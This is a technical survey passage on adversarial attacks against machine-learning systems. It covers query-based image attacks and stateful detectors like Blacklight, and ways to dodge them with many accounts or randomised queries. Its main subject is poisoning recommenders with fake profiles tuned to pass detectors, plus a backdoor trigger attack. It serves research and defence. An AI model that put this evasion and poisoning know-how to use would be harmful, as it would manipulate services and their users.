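Score-based attacks now need far fewer queries than the original one-pixel searches, which took more than 12,000 on average. Gupta and colleagues' attack, which draws coloured lines over about 1% of an ImageNet picture, took an average of 231 to 1,045 rounds of queries, depending on the network. They argue for keeping the number low because queries take time, cost money and may run into a provider's rate limit.

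Returning only labels doesn't prevent a sparse attack either. *RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) starts with a heavily altered image that already gets the wrong label. It restores groups of original values and keeps each restoration only if the label stays wrong. Each attempt takes one query. Starting from a wrong label avoids having to compare candidates that all leave the label unchanged. On CIFAR-10, 61% of targeted attacks succeeded with at most 1% of the values changed, which is about 30 values, or the equivalent of ten whole pixels.

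However, a provider can notice when an account submits thousands of nearly identical images. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) built a detector that stores a compact description of every query from an account. It raises an alarm when a new query's average distance to its 50 nearest earlier queries falls below a threshold. They set the threshold so that only 0.1% of CIFAR-10 training images, submitted in random order, would cause a false alarm. After each alarm, the provider cancels the account and clears its history.

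Two label-only attacks eventually succeeded every time, but one took 325,200 queries and set off 6,377 alarms, while the other took 14,720 queries and set off 288. The detector needs 50 earlier queries before it can raise an alarm, so it can raise at most one every 51 queries. That limit works out to about 6,376 and 289 alarms for the two attacks, so the detector raised nearly as many as it could. One-pixel queries should be just as easy to detect, because any two candidates differ in at most two pixels. If they are, a search with 16,000 queries would use up about 310 accounts. However, Chen and colleagues didn't test this attack, and they had some evidence that detection is harder when a service returns probabilities.

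Attackers can disguise their queries, for example by rotating each image or changing its brightness, but the attacks that Chen and colleagues disguised in such ways still set off at least 100 alarms on average. Using many accounts is a simpler way to avoid detection. *Blacklight* (2020), which introduced a rival detector of the same name, criticises the 2019 design for flagging only a small share of an attack's queries, so that a persistent attacker with enough accounts can finish the search.

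*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reports that defences such as Blacklight have cut the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0%. But in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), Blacklight caught none of the runs of a new attack that varied its queries at random, though it caught 95% to 100% of the runs of each competing attack. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) warns that systems that look for similar queries could also flag harmless ones, such as a series of stills from a security camera.

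None of these detectors can catch an attacker who computes the perturbation on a substitute model and submits only the finished image. Training the substitute may take queries, but Papernot and colleagues point out that several cooperating users could split them.

### Universal perturbations

A universal perturbation partly removes the need to have the exact input, because the attacker can find the perturbation without the victim's picture or the model's response to it. Such perturbations often fool other networks too, so the attacker may not need access to the target model either.

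The attacker still has to add the perturbation to the victim's picture, which means changing nearly every pixel and aligning the pattern with the image as the classifier receives it. An attacker who had tampered with the software between a camera and a classifier could add the same pattern to every frame without looking at any of them, but one who could only send the classifier's owner extra photographs could not add it to the victim's picture.

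Su and colleagues call universal and one-pixel perturbations opposite extremes in the number of pixels changed. The one-pixel attacker also needs the image earlier, before the search for a perturbation can begin, whereas the universal attacker needs only a way to alter the image once the perturbation is ready.

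## How an attacker reaches a model through its ratings

A recommender system predicts which films, shops or songs each user will like, usually from all its users' ratings. An attacker who wants it to recommend a particular film can rarely edit the ratings of the users who are meant to see the recommendation. Tang, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, point out that this would require breaking into their accounts. But almost anyone can open new accounts and rate things. These ratings change the data the system learns from, and the attacker then has to wait until the system trains on it.

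### The rating matrix and matrix factorisation

The rating matrix $R$ has a row for each user and a column for each item, and its entry $r_{ui}$ is the rating that user $u$ gave item $i$. Most entries are missing, and the recommender predicts them. In MovieLens 100K, a standard collection of film ratings, 943 users gave 100,000 ratings to 1,682 films, so about 94% of the matrix is empty.

Matrix factorisation gives each user a short list of numbers $x_u$ and each item a list $y_i$ of the same length. These numbers are called factors. To predict a rating, the system multiplies the matching factors and adds up the results:

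$$\hat r_{ui} = x_u \cdot y_i.$$

If a user's factors are (2, 0.5) and a film's are (1.5, 1), the prediction is 3 + 0.5 = 3.5. A factor may turn out to reflect something like how funny a film is, but nobody assigns these meanings in advance. Training finds the numbers by minimising

$$\sum_{(u,i)\in E} (r_{ui} - x_u \cdot y_i)^2 \;+\; \lambda\Big(\sum_u \|x_u\|_2^2 + \sum_i \|y_i\|_2^2\Big),$$

where $E$ is the set of known ratings. The first part is the squared error on those ratings. The second part, called regularisation, penalises large factors, and the constant $\lambda$ sets its weight. It matters most for users and items with few ratings, whose factors could otherwise take extreme values.

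Training often alternates between the two sets of factors. If the item factors stay fixed, there is an exact formula for the best factors of each user, and if the user factors stay fixed, there is one for each item. With a single factor and no regularisation, the item formula is

$$y_i = \frac{\sum_u x_u r_{ui}}{\sum_u x_u^2},$$

with both sums running over the users who rated the item. Shams and Leith (2024), in *Evaluating Impact of User-Cluster Targeted Attacks in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders*, use the general version to trace how an attack spreads. They note that fake accounts can't change a real user's factors as long as the item factors stay fixed, because the real user's own ratings are the same as before. The attack gets to real users through the item factors, which everyone shares.

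Once trained, the system recommends to each user the $N$ items with the highest predictions among those the user hasn't rated. The hit ratio is the share of real users whose recommendations include the attacker's target item.

### Fake profiles

A fake profile is an invented account and its ratings. The attacker gives the target item the highest possible rating to promote it, or the lowest to demote it. The attacker also rates other items, called fillers, so that the account looks normal and the recommender treats it as similar to real users. Real users tend to rate few items, so attackers limit the fillers, typically to 10 or 20.

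The older methods for choosing fillers are simple, and *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2018) describes several. A random attack picks the fillers at random and draws their ratings from a normal distribution fitted to all the ratings in the system. An average attack fits a separate distribution to each filler item, so a film that most people like gets mostly good ratings from the fake users too. A bandwagon attack includes some popular items to reach the many users who rated them.

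### A worked example with one factor

Suppose each user and item has one factor and there is no regularisation. Four users with factor 1 have rated an item 4, 4, 5 and 3. The item's factor is 16/4 = 4, so the system predicts a rating of 4 for any other user with factor 1. An attacker now adds fake users who rate the item 1, and the system recalculates the item's factor:

| Real raters, all with factor 1 | Fake raters | Prediction for a user with factor 1 |
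|---|---|---|
| 4 | none | 4 |
| 4 | 1 with factor 1 | 17/5 = 3.4 |
| 4 | 2 with factor 1 | 18/6 = 3 |
| 400, with the same average | 2 with factor 1 | 1,602/402 = 3.99 |
| 400, with the same average | 200 with factor 1 | 1,800/600 = 3 |
| 4 | 1 with factor 3 | 19/13 = 1.46 |

When all the factors are 1, the prediction is the average rating, and the attacker needs one fake user for every two real raters to bring it down from 4 to 3. A single fake user with factor 3 does far more damage. Before the attack, the model would predict 3 × 4 = 12 for this user, so a rating of 1 is an error of 11. The loss squares the errors, so minimizing it lowers the item's factor sharply.

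The attacker can't set a factor directly, but the filler ratings largely determine it. Suppose the fake user rates 20 filler items with factor 1, which users with factor 1 would rate 1, and gives each of them a 3. On their own, these ratings would give the fake user a factor of 3. The low rating for the target pulls the factor down somewhat. If the system keeps recalculating the fake user's factor and the target's factor in turn, with everything else fixed, they settle at 2.71 and 1.65. The prediction for a real user with factor 1 thus falls from 4 to 1.65, mostly because of ratings for *other* items. (Regularisation and a larger number of factors would weaken the effect in a real system, where nobody gives a 12.)

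The number of real ratings matters as much in real data. Shams and Leith conclude that items with few ratings from the targeted group of users are the easiest to move. In their 2018 study, Fang and colleagues tested attacks on matrix factorisation with two datasets, adding one fake user for every 100 real ones. On MovieLens 100K, the random attack raised the average hit ratio of ten target items from 1.04% to 1.25%. On a set of Amazon video ratings, it raised the ratio from 0.01% to 41.42%. A MovieLens film has 59 real ratings on average, and each target film received about 9 fake ones. An Amazon video has between four and five real ratings on average, and each target video received about 51 fake ones. A more elaborate attack, optimised for a different kind of recommender, did no better than the random attack on MovieLens and hardly better on Amazon.

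### Two nested problems

To find the best fake profiles, an attacker has to take the retraining into account. Write $\tilde R$ for the fake rows and $\theta$ for all the factors. The attack is then one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\min_{\tilde R}\; L_{\text{adv}}\big(\theta^*\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \big[L_{\text{train}}(R, \theta) + L_{\text{train}}(\tilde R, \theta)\big].$$

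The recommender solves the inner problem by fitting its factors to the real and fake rows together, with no indication of which are fake. The attacker solves the outer problem, where the loss $L_{\text{adv}}$ might be the average predicted rating of a rival's film. Adversarial training of image classifiers is also a nested problem, but the attacker's search is the inner problem and training is the outer one.

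An attacker cannot try every possible set of fake rows. Tang and colleagues ran a small experiment with 100 fake users and 300 items, where the data recorded only whether a user had clicked on an item. Even this allows $2^{30{,}000}$ sets of fake rows, and testing each one takes a training run. The one-pixel attacker had 17 billion options and could test each with a single query.

A gradient would narrow the search, but it has two parts:

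$$\nabla_{\tilde R} L_{\text{adv}} = \frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial \tilde R} + \frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial \theta^*}\cdot\frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial \tilde R}.$$

Fake ratings can affect the attacker's loss directly, with the model held fixed, and indirectly, through training. An image attacker needs only the direct effect of changing the image, since the classifier stays fixed. For matrix factorisation, the direct effect of fake ratings is usually zero, because the prediction for a real user is $x_u \cdot y_i$, which contains no fake ratings.

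The one-factor example shows what the second part contributes. If a fake user with factor $z$ gives the item a rating $w$, the item's factor becomes

$$y = \frac{16 + zw}{4 + z^2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial w} = \frac{z}{4 + z^2}.$$

For $z = 1$ this is 0.2, so lowering the fake rating from 5 to 1 lowers the prediction for a user with factor 1 by 0.8, from 4.2 to 3.4. An attacker who held the model fixed would get a gradient of zero and conclude that the rating made no difference.

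### Computing the gradient through training

The exact method treats training as one long calculation and runs backpropagation through every step. It has to store the factors from each step, so time and memory grow with the length of training. In a small experiment, Tang and colleagues trained the recommender for 100 steps. The target item's hit ratio was 56.8% with backpropagation through all 100 steps and 36.8% with backpropagation through only the last five.

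*Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2016) had already described a method that takes less computation. It derives a formula for how an item's factors respond to one fake rating, using the fact that each factor is the best one given all the others when training has finished. With one factor and no regularisation, the formula reduces to the expression above. It treats the real users' factors as constant, although a full retraining would change them too.

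Li and colleagues' formula follows a fake rating into the item factors and leaves out only what happens afterwards, so Tang and colleagues are too harsh when they write that all earlier optimised attacks ignored the second part of the gradient. The omission still seems to weaken the attack. Using check-ins from Gowalla, a location-sharing service, Tang and colleagues generated two sets of fake users, one with this kind of shortcut and the other by following the last tenth of the training steps. The second set worked much better against most of the recommenders they tried.

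### Sixty-four learned fake users

An attacker can also work without formulas by changing the fake ratings slightly, retraining the model and checking the result. In *Adversarial Recommendation*, Christakopoulou and Banerjee (2018) used this method to attack matrix factorisation on MovieLens with 64 fake users, about 6% of all accounts in the smaller dataset and 1% in the larger one.

They first trained a generative adversarial network to produce realistic profiles. This is a pair of neural networks, one of which generates examples while the other tries to tell them from real ones. Because the design they used was made for images, they folded each user's 1,682 ratings into a picture of 29 by 58 pixels. They then adjusted the profiles to serve the attacker's goal. Write $f(\tilde R)$ for the attacker's loss after retraining on the fake rows $\tilde R$. Each step estimated the gradient as

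$$\nabla f(\tilde R) \approx \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{h=1}^{K} \big[f(\tilde R + \alpha D_h) - f(\tilde R)\big]\, D_h,$$

where the $D_h$ are $K$ directions computed from the fake rows themselves and $\alpha$ is the size of the trial change. After each step they clipped the ratings to the range from 0 to 5, where 0 means "not rated". With $K = 5$ and up to 21 steps, one attack could take 126 retrainings. Each was short, since it started from the factors of the previous one.

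The attacks on a single prediction nearly always worked. For each of 70 films, Christakopoulou and Banerjee chose a user who hadn't rated it and tried to lower the predicted rating by one point. They counted any drop as a success, and 68 of the 70 predictions fell. Some of these drops could be chance, because retraining moves predictions both ways, but chance alone would hardly lower 68 of 70. In a more practical test, they tried to remove the top recommendation from a user's list. That film lost first place for 134 of 135 users, and in a separate test it left the top ten for 53 of 55.

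Lowering a film's average predicted rating across all users who hadn't rated it was much harder. The average reached the goal of a one-point drop for only 6 of 29 films. It fell by less than a point for 17 and didn't fall at all for the other 6. Some users' predicted ratings went down while others went up, so the changes partly cancelled out.

Targeting only the user with the highest predicted rating for a film also lowered other users' high predictions. When the attackers did this for *The Joy Luck Club*, the average prediction among users who hadn't rated it fell by only 0.48, but it fell by 8 for the five users with the highest predictions and rose by nearly 6 for the five with the lowest. The targeted user's predictions fell by more than 60 for the best-matched films and rose by about 70 for the worst-matched ones.

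Ratings in this system run from 0 to 5, so a drop of 60 means that some predictions must have been far off the scale before the attack, after it, or both. This is possible because each prediction is a product of factors, which has no upper or lower limit. Weak regularisation is a likely cause, as $\lambda$ was only 0.001. The recommender also used 40 factors per user and item, which on the smaller dataset meant fitting 105,000 numbers to at most 100,000 ratings. When Christakopoulou and Banerjee attacked groups of films in a model with $\lambda$ at 0.1, the largest fall in a group's average prediction was 10.9%. The huge shifts suggest that the attack scrambled the order of the recommendations, but they are weak evidence of how far it would move predictions in a well-fitted system.

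### Choosing fillers by influence

Fang, Gong and Liu (2020), in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, aimed directly at the hit ratio, which matters more to a seller than the predicted rating. Like a classifier's label, the hit ratio jumps and has no useful slope. So for each real user $u$, they compared the target $t$ with every item $i$ on the user's list and added up

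$$g(\hat r_{ui} - \hat r_{ut}), \qquad g(a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a/b}}.$$

With $b = 0.01$, each term is close to 1 if the other item is clearly ahead of the target and close to 0 if it is clearly behind. The sum is roughly the number of items ahead of the target.

They didn't add this up over all users. They kept the 400 whose ratings had the most influence on the predictions for the target item. One could measure a rating's influence by deleting it and retraining, but that would take a training run for every rating. An influence function estimates the result from the trained model instead. The estimated change in a prediction $\hat r$ when one rating is deleted is

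$$\frac{1}{|E|}\,\nabla_\theta \hat r^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell,$$

where $|E|$ is the number of ratings, $\ell$ is the loss on the deleted rating and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The last factor measures how strongly the deleted rating had been pulling on the model. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ converts this pull into a change in the factors, and $\nabla_\theta \hat r$ converts that into a change in the prediction.

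The attack then builds its fake users one at a time:

1. The attacker lets the new user's ratings take any value from 0 to the maximum, and uses the gradient through training to find the values that help the target most.
2. The 20 items with the highest values become the fillers.
3. The attacker discards the values themselves and draws each filler rating from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of that item's real ratings.
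4. The target gets the maximum rating, and the finished profile joins the data before the attacker starts on the next one.

The optimisation therefore decides *which* items a fake user rates, while the ratings imitate those of real users.

The test used Yelp data with 11,534 users and 504,713 ratings. Without an attack, an average of 0.15% of users had the target item in their top ten recommendations. Adding about 58 fake users (0.5% of the number of real ones), with about 1,200 ratings in total, raised this to 22.62%, or from about 17 people to 2,600. When the number of fake users was 5% of the number of real ones, the share was 68.13%. These figures are averages over only ten target items, in tests where the attacker knew all the ratings and the recommender's settings. The attack still worked when the attacker knew only some of the ratings and had to guess the number of factors in the recommender.

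The influence function contributed little. With 0.5% fake users, using all the real users instead of the 400 most influential gave 23.04%, slightly more than the full method. The full method did better in the other nine comparisons on the Yelp data and a set of Amazon music ratings, but never by more than two percentage points. Even an attack by Li and colleagues with randomly chosen fillers reached 16.23% with 0.5% fake users and 64.42% with 5%.

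### Detecting fake profiles

A provider can look for accounts whose ratings are unusual. One common measure takes each of a user's ratings, divides its distance from the item's average by the number of ratings the item has, and averages the results. If a fake user gives 5 to an item with four ratings that average 3, that rating contributes 2/4 = 0.5. A rating one point from the average of an item with 100 ratings contributes only 0.01, so an extreme rating stands out more on an obscure item. Other measures include the variance of a user's ratings around the item averages, and the gap between a user's top ratings and their other ratings.

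In 2020, Fang and colleagues trained a classifier on six such measures, using 800 real users and 800 fake ones from the same attack it would later face. They removed every account it flagged and retrained the recommender. These are the hit ratios on Yelp with 0.5% fake users:

| Attack | No detector | After removing flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15% | 0.10% |
| Li and colleagues, random fillers | 16.23% | 0.62% |
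| Li and colleagues, imitating real users | 17.57% | 2.78% |
| Fang and colleagues (2020) | 22.62% | 4.74% |

The detector removed most of the effect in all three cases, but it removed the least where the profiles imitated real users. It also helped less against larger attacks. With 5% fake users, the hit ratio of the 2020 attack fell only from 68.13% to 45.01%. A real provider would probably do worse, because it wouldn't have hundreds of labelled examples of the attack in progress.

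In a 2018 study by Fang and colleagues, such a detector missed between 0% and 55% of the fake users on MovieLens and the Amazon video ratings, and wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of the real ones. Because real users far outnumber fake ones, even this low rate of false alarms can flag more real users than fake ones. In the Amazon data, with 5,073 real users and 51 fakes from the study's own attack, the detector would catch about 40 fakes and flag about 370 real users, or about nine for every fake caught.

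The detector tended to miss a larger share of the fake users when there were more of them. The researchers suggest that larger groups of fakes are more varied. The fakes may also make one another harder to detect. If 51 of them give a 5 to the item with four ratings, its average rises to 4.85 and it now has 55 ratings, so each fake's contribution to the first measure falls from 0.5 to about 0.003.

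Li and colleagues tried to design fake profiles that would pass a t-test comparing the items rated by fake and real users. Their attack with random fillers failed the test ($p < 0.05$). They then added random noise to the search and a penalty for departing from each item's usual ratings. These changes raised the p-value to about 0.7, so the test found no significant difference, but they also made the attack slightly less effective. The profiles were designed to pass only this test, and the classifier with six measures still removed most of their effect.

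Christakopoulou and Banerjee also report that their fake users stayed close to the real ones, but their evidence is weaker. For each film, they compared the shares of real and fake users who gave each rating, counting "not rated" as a rating. Since 94% of the user-film pairs in MovieLens 100K have no rating, 64 accounts that had rated nothing would differ from the real users by only about 0.06 on one of the measures they used, which runs from 0 to 1.

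Fake users can also look normal individually but suspicious as a group. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes detectors that cluster users and treat small clusters as suspect. In the Gowalla experiment, Tang and colleagues plotted the factors of their optimised fake users. The fake users didn't form a cluster in the model that the attacker had used to design them, but they looked suspicious in a different type of recommender. A provider that has identified a few fakes could therefore check the accounts nearest to them in several models.

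### Images and ratings compared

Attacks on images depend on six assumptions about access, most of which are false for ratings or hold only in a changed form. The last two rows of the table cover side effects and what an attacker must do to avoid detection.

| | Altering an image | Adding ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker holds the exact input | Yes | No. The real user's row is out of reach, though often public |
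| Attacker can write any allowed value | Yes, at any pixel | Yes, but only in the fake rows |
| Model stays fixed | Yes | No. The attack has no effect until the model retrains |
| Attacker gets the model's response | At once, by query or calculation | After the next retraining, or earlier from a copy |
| Trials are cheap and unnoticed | Often, up to thousands of queries | Only on a copy, where each trial takes some retraining. On the real system, each leaves accounts and ratings behind |
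| One wrong answer is enough | Yes | Seldom. A seller needs many users' lists |
| Side effects | None on other images | Predictions change for other users and items |
| What counts as inconspicuous | A small change to one picture | Profiles that resemble real users, singly and together, and little disturbance elsewhere |

The rating attacker has less control than the image attacker but needs less access. The service invites people to submit ratings, so the attacker doesn't have to intercept a file or tamper with a camera. The attack can also affect thousands of users at once, and it keeps working until the provider finds and removes the fake ratings.

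However, the attacker has to predict the result of training that hasn't happened yet. The attacker develops the fake profiles on a copy of the recommender, and other people will have added ratings by the time the real one retrains. Christakopoulou and Banerjee avoided this difficulty by assuming that the recommender retrained after every adjustment to the fake profiles and that the attacker could see its predictions each time. An attacker without that access would have to build a substitute recommender.

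Image attacks don't have side effects, because perturbing one picture doesn't change the label of any other. Christakopoulou and Banerjee contrast their attack with the one-pixel attack on this point, arguing that attacks on recommenders can have much larger effects because these systems assume that similar users like similar things. A change aimed at one user therefore spreads to others, as it did with *The Joy Luck Club*.

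For the attacker, this spread can be a benefit or a risk, since a provider may notice if its recommendations suddenly get worse. Li and colleagues made the trade-off explicit by letting the attacker maximise

$$\mu_1 \times (\text{total squared change in all predictions}) + \mu_2 \times (\text{predicted ratings of the target}).$$

A saboteur who wants to make the system useless sets $\mu_1 = 1$ and $\mu_2 = 0$. A seller who wants to promote one product and leave only a "light trace" sets $\mu_1 = -1$ and $\mu_2 = 1$, which penalizes any disturbance elsewhere. Even without such a penalty, the side effects can be hard to notice. In a small experiment by Tang and colleagues, the target's hit ratio rose steadily while the system still recommended items that users had really chosen about as well as before.

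## How far image attack methods carry over to ratings

An attacker can use gradient methods on any numbers that affect a model's loss, not just pixels. Researchers have tried these methods on the factors that recommenders learn for users and items, and on the product photographs that some recommenders use. An outsider can change the photographs but not the factors.

### Perturbing the learned factors

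Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations on Recommender Systems Embeddings*, attacked a matrix factorisation model that ranks items instead of predicting ratings. For a user $u$, an item $i$ that the user has chosen and an item $j$ that the user hasn't, its loss is

$$-\log \sigma(x_u \cdot y_i - x_u \cdot y_j), \qquad \sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}},$$

which is small when the chosen item scores much higher. The attack computes the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to all the factors and adds the perturbation $\epsilon\, g / \|g\|_2$. The researchers call this the fast gradient sign method, although it doesn't take signs. It keeps the direction of the gradient and sets its L2 size to $\epsilon$. The repeated version takes steps of length $\epsilon/4$ and keeps each factor within $\epsilon$ of its original value.

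To measure the damage, they hid one item that each user had really chosen and checked where it appeared in the user's top ten. The score is 1 for first place, less for lower places and 0 if the item is missing. These are the average scores on music data from Last.fm with $\epsilon = 0.5$:

| | Ordinary recommender | Adversarially trained recommender |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 0.2033 | 0.2421 |
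| One step | 0.1216 | 0.2147 |
| 50 steps from a random start | 0.0051 | 0.1106 |

After only 25 steps, the ordinary recommender was about as bad as one that recommends at random. Anelli and colleagues conclude that repeated steps need only a fifth of the budget to do the same damage as a single step. But the single step has a total L2 size of 0.5, while the repeated attack limits only the change to each separate factor. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, 25 steps of length 0.025 can add up to 0.625, so the repeated attack may be little or no smaller in L2 size.

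The adversarial training used here perturbs the learned factors instead of the input, as *Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Free* (2023) describes. Adversarial training usually lowers the accuracy of image classifiers, but here it improved the score on unperturbed factors. It also made the recommendations less varied, reducing the number of different songs in all users' top tens from 6,220 to 3,847.

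No outside user can carry out this attack, and Anelli and colleagues say they don't have an intruder in mind. They want to know whether a small shift in the factors, such as an update after new users join, could ruin the recommendations. The gradient gives the worst direction for such a shift, and an ordinary update is unlikely to move the factors that way. They cite an earlier experiment with $\epsilon = 1$, in which random noise lowered the ranking score by 10% and a gradient perturbation by 55%.

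### Perturbed product photographs

Many shops let sellers upload product pictures. If the recommender uses those pictures, a seller can edit part of its input directly. Cohen, Sar Shalom and colleagues (2021) tested such edits on Amazon data in *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems*. Their recommenders use ResNet, a publicly available image network, to turn each photograph into a list $f$ of 2,048 numbers. A learned part of the recommender then converts $f$ into a contribution to the item's score $s$ for each user.

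A seller who knows all the parameters can compute how $s$ changes with each value in the picture $p$ and take signed steps, as in the basic iterative method. The researchers changed each value by at most one brightness level per step and stopped after 20 steps, because more steps made noise visible on white backgrounds.

A seller who can't see inside the recommender can still split the gradient in two:

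$$\nabla_p\, s = J^{\top}\, \nabla_f\, s.$$

The table $J$ lists how much each number in $f$ changes with each value in the picture. It depends only on ResNet, so the seller can compute it on their own computer. The other part, $\nabla_f\, s$, is the rate at which the score changes with each number in $f$. To estimate it, the seller uploads 32 slightly different versions of the photograph and records how much each one changes the score. This gives 32 equations for 2,048 unknowns, and the seller uses the solution with the smallest L2 norm. If the shop shows only a ranking, the seller replaces the score with $1 - \text{rank}/N$, where $N$ is the number of items. Twenty steps take 640 uploads.

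Each attack tried to get one random item onto one chosen user's list. The table shows how often the item reached the top 20, over 100 such pairs:

| What the attacker sees | Clothing | Electronics |
|---|---|---|
| All the parameters | 91% | 60% |
| Scores | 58% | 27% |
| The full ranking | 53% | 27% |
| Only the top 1% of the ranking | 23% | 50% |

Almost none of these items would have been in the top 20 before the attack, since the clothing catalogue alone has 455,412 items. The attack worked even on electronics, where using pictures improved the recommender's accuracy by only 2%. It's odd that seeing less of the ranking helped on electronics, but with 100 pairs, chance is unlikely to explain a difference of 23 percentage points.

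The attack makes a targeted change to one picture, but these percentages aren't shares of all users. The attacker saw the chosen user's scores or rankings by opening an account with the same purchase history, which requires knowing that history. When the attacker tried to promote an item to everyone and saw only the top 1% of the ranking, the item reached the lists of about 1.6% of users. A change that raised the item's score for one random user often lowered it for many others.

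Copying the photograph of the most popular item in the category moved products up by thousands of places on average, but almost never into the top 20. The attack therefore depends on a computed perturbation, much as image attacks do. It also works only if the recommender rescores the item after each upload, and a shop could easily notice a seller who replaces an item's photograph hundreds of times.

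### One fake account

In *Single-User Injection for Invisible Shilling Attack against Recommender Systems*, Huang and Li (2023) cite the one-pixel attack as a model for their SUI-Attack, which promotes an item with a single fake account. That account can interact with up to 50 items. The attacker can see everyone's ratings but not the recommender's design or parameters.

The attack describes each user and item by ten statistics, such as how far the ratings are from the average and what share of them are the maximum. A neural network then generates statistics for the fake user, trained so that they look realistic and have a large estimated influence on the recommender. The attack compares them with the statistics of items that share a rater with the target, plus some popular items, and picks the best matches. The whole procedure tries to minimise

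$$-\sum_u \log \frac{e^{\hat r_{ut}}}{\sum_j e^{\hat r_{uj}}},$$

which falls as the predicted score of the target $t$ rises relative to the other items. The attack is therefore aimed, and "one" means one account.

The smallest of the three datasets, on tools and home improvement, has 1,208 users. These are the shares of users who had the target in their top 50 there:

| Recommender | One random fake user | SUI-Attack, one fake user | Best older method, 50 fake users |
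|---|---|---|---|
| ItemCF (similarity between items) | 0.010 | 0.194 | 0.295 |
| WMF (matrix factorisation) | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.081 |
| LightGCN (graph network) | 0.000 | 0.023 | 0.151 |
| VAE (neural network) | 0.203 | 0.636 | 0.992 |
| NCF (neural network) | 0.301 | 0.481 | 0.883 |

For ItemCF, one account put the target on about 234 users' lists, compared with 356 for the best attack with 50 accounts. For matrix factorisation, the single account reached only about 8 users. In 16 of the 21 pairings of three datasets with seven recommenders, it achieved at least half the hit ratio of the best older method with 50 accounts.

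Huang and Li don't report the hit ratio before the attack. With 8,491 items, a random list of 50 would include the target about 0.6% of the time, so the 1.0% for ItemCF with a random fake user is probably close to the starting rate. One random account is unlikely to have caused the 20% for VAE or the 30% for NCF, so those targets may already have been on many lists. However, another simple attack with one account gave a hit ratio of zero for VAE, which suggests that the results also vary a lot between training runs.

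The small dataset helps the attacker because its items have only 3.3 ratings each on average. Suppose a recommender measures the similarity of two items by the number of users who rated both, divided by the square root of the product of their numbers of raters. Two items with three raters each and none in common have a similarity of 0. A fake user who rates both raises it to $1/\sqrt{4 \times 4} = 0.25$. If each item had 100 raters, the similarity would rise only to about 0.01. All three datasets have fewer than 3,000 users, so the results are weak evidence of how one account would affect a large shop.

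Huang and Li call the attack "invisible" in their title because they considered a single fake user too hard to detect. They didn't test this, and ran their detection experiment on a version with 50 fake users instead. The single account may still be noticeable, since it can have up to 50 interactions, while the average user in the smallest dataset has 24.

### One changed entry

One entry in the data is a closer counterpart to one pixel. In *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations*, Oh and colleagues (2022) deleted, inserted or replaced a single interaction, retrained the recommender and compared all users' recommendations before and after. Their recommenders predict a user's next choice from the order of earlier choices.

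CASPER looks for the interaction that affects the most later interactions. It draws an arrow from each interaction to the same user's next one and to the next one with the same item. It then counts how many interactions each one leads to through the arrows, and changes the one with the highest count. CASPER needs the training data but not the model's gradients or parameters.

To compare two rankings, the researchers used rank-biased overlap, which is 1 for identical rankings:

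$$(1-p)\sum_{d} p^{\,d-1}\, \frac{\text{number of items in both top-}d\text{ lists}}{d}.$$

These are the results on Foursquare data, with 192,602 visits by 2,106 users to 5,597 places:

| Change to one interaction | LSTM | TiSASRec | JODIE | LatentCross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a random one | 0.780 | 0.912 | 0.832 | 0.934 |
| Deleting the one CASPER picks | 0.771 | 0.845 | 0.790 | 0.666 |
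| Replacing its item with an unpopular one | 0.762 | 0.847 | 0.523 | 0.519 |

Oh and colleagues say that two random rankings score about 0.5, so the lowest values look like complete reshuffling. That figure fits a plain average over all depths, but not the formula with the recommended $p = 0.9$, which would give two random rankings of 5,597 items a score of about 0.002. If they used a plain average, the scores mostly reflect the order of items far down the list, which users never see. They also compared the top tens directly and found that these changed too, especially for users whose recommendations were already inaccurate.

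Retraining can change a model even when the data stay the same, because training starts from random numbers and usually shuffles the data. The researchers fixed the random seed and the starting values within each comparison, so the changed interaction must have caused the difference. But they don't report how much the lists change when only the seed differs. If a new seed changes them just as much, the experiment shows that training is unstable in general, not that recommenders are especially sensitive to their data.

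Which interaction was changed made almost no difference for LSTM but a large difference for LatentCross. Early interactions mattered most, because these recommenders process the data in time order, so an early change affects every later update. This limits an attacker, who can add new interactions but can't change old ones. For LatentCross, replacing the item in a random user's *last* interaction left an overlap of 0.985.

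Here "one" does mean one entry, but nobody chooses which items move up when that entry changes. The rankings are unstable, yet the recommenders' average accuracy hardly changes. Oh and colleagues attribute this to training, which rewards a model for placing the user's actual next choice near the top but leaves the order of the other items largely free.

### One account as a trigger

*Single-Node Trigger Backdoor Attacks in Graph-Based Recommendation Systems* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that also adds one fake user but relies on a backdoor, a hidden weakness that someone builds into a model during training and activates later. The researchers trained the recommender together with a network that generates the fake user, and activated the backdoor by connecting the fake user to 20 target items.

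On four datasets with between 20,982 and 52,643 users, the attack succeeded for 99% to 100% of the targeted users. On average, target items took up 71% to 92% of those users' top-ten lists. "One" again means one account, and the attack targets chosen items and a chosen group of users.

These rates are much higher than those of SUI-Attack and were measured on much larger datasets, but the attacker also has much more power. Someone who can only open an account can't train a backdoor into a shop's recommender. The comparison with older attacks that inject many fake users is therefore unequal. Those attacks reached at most 87% of the targeted users.

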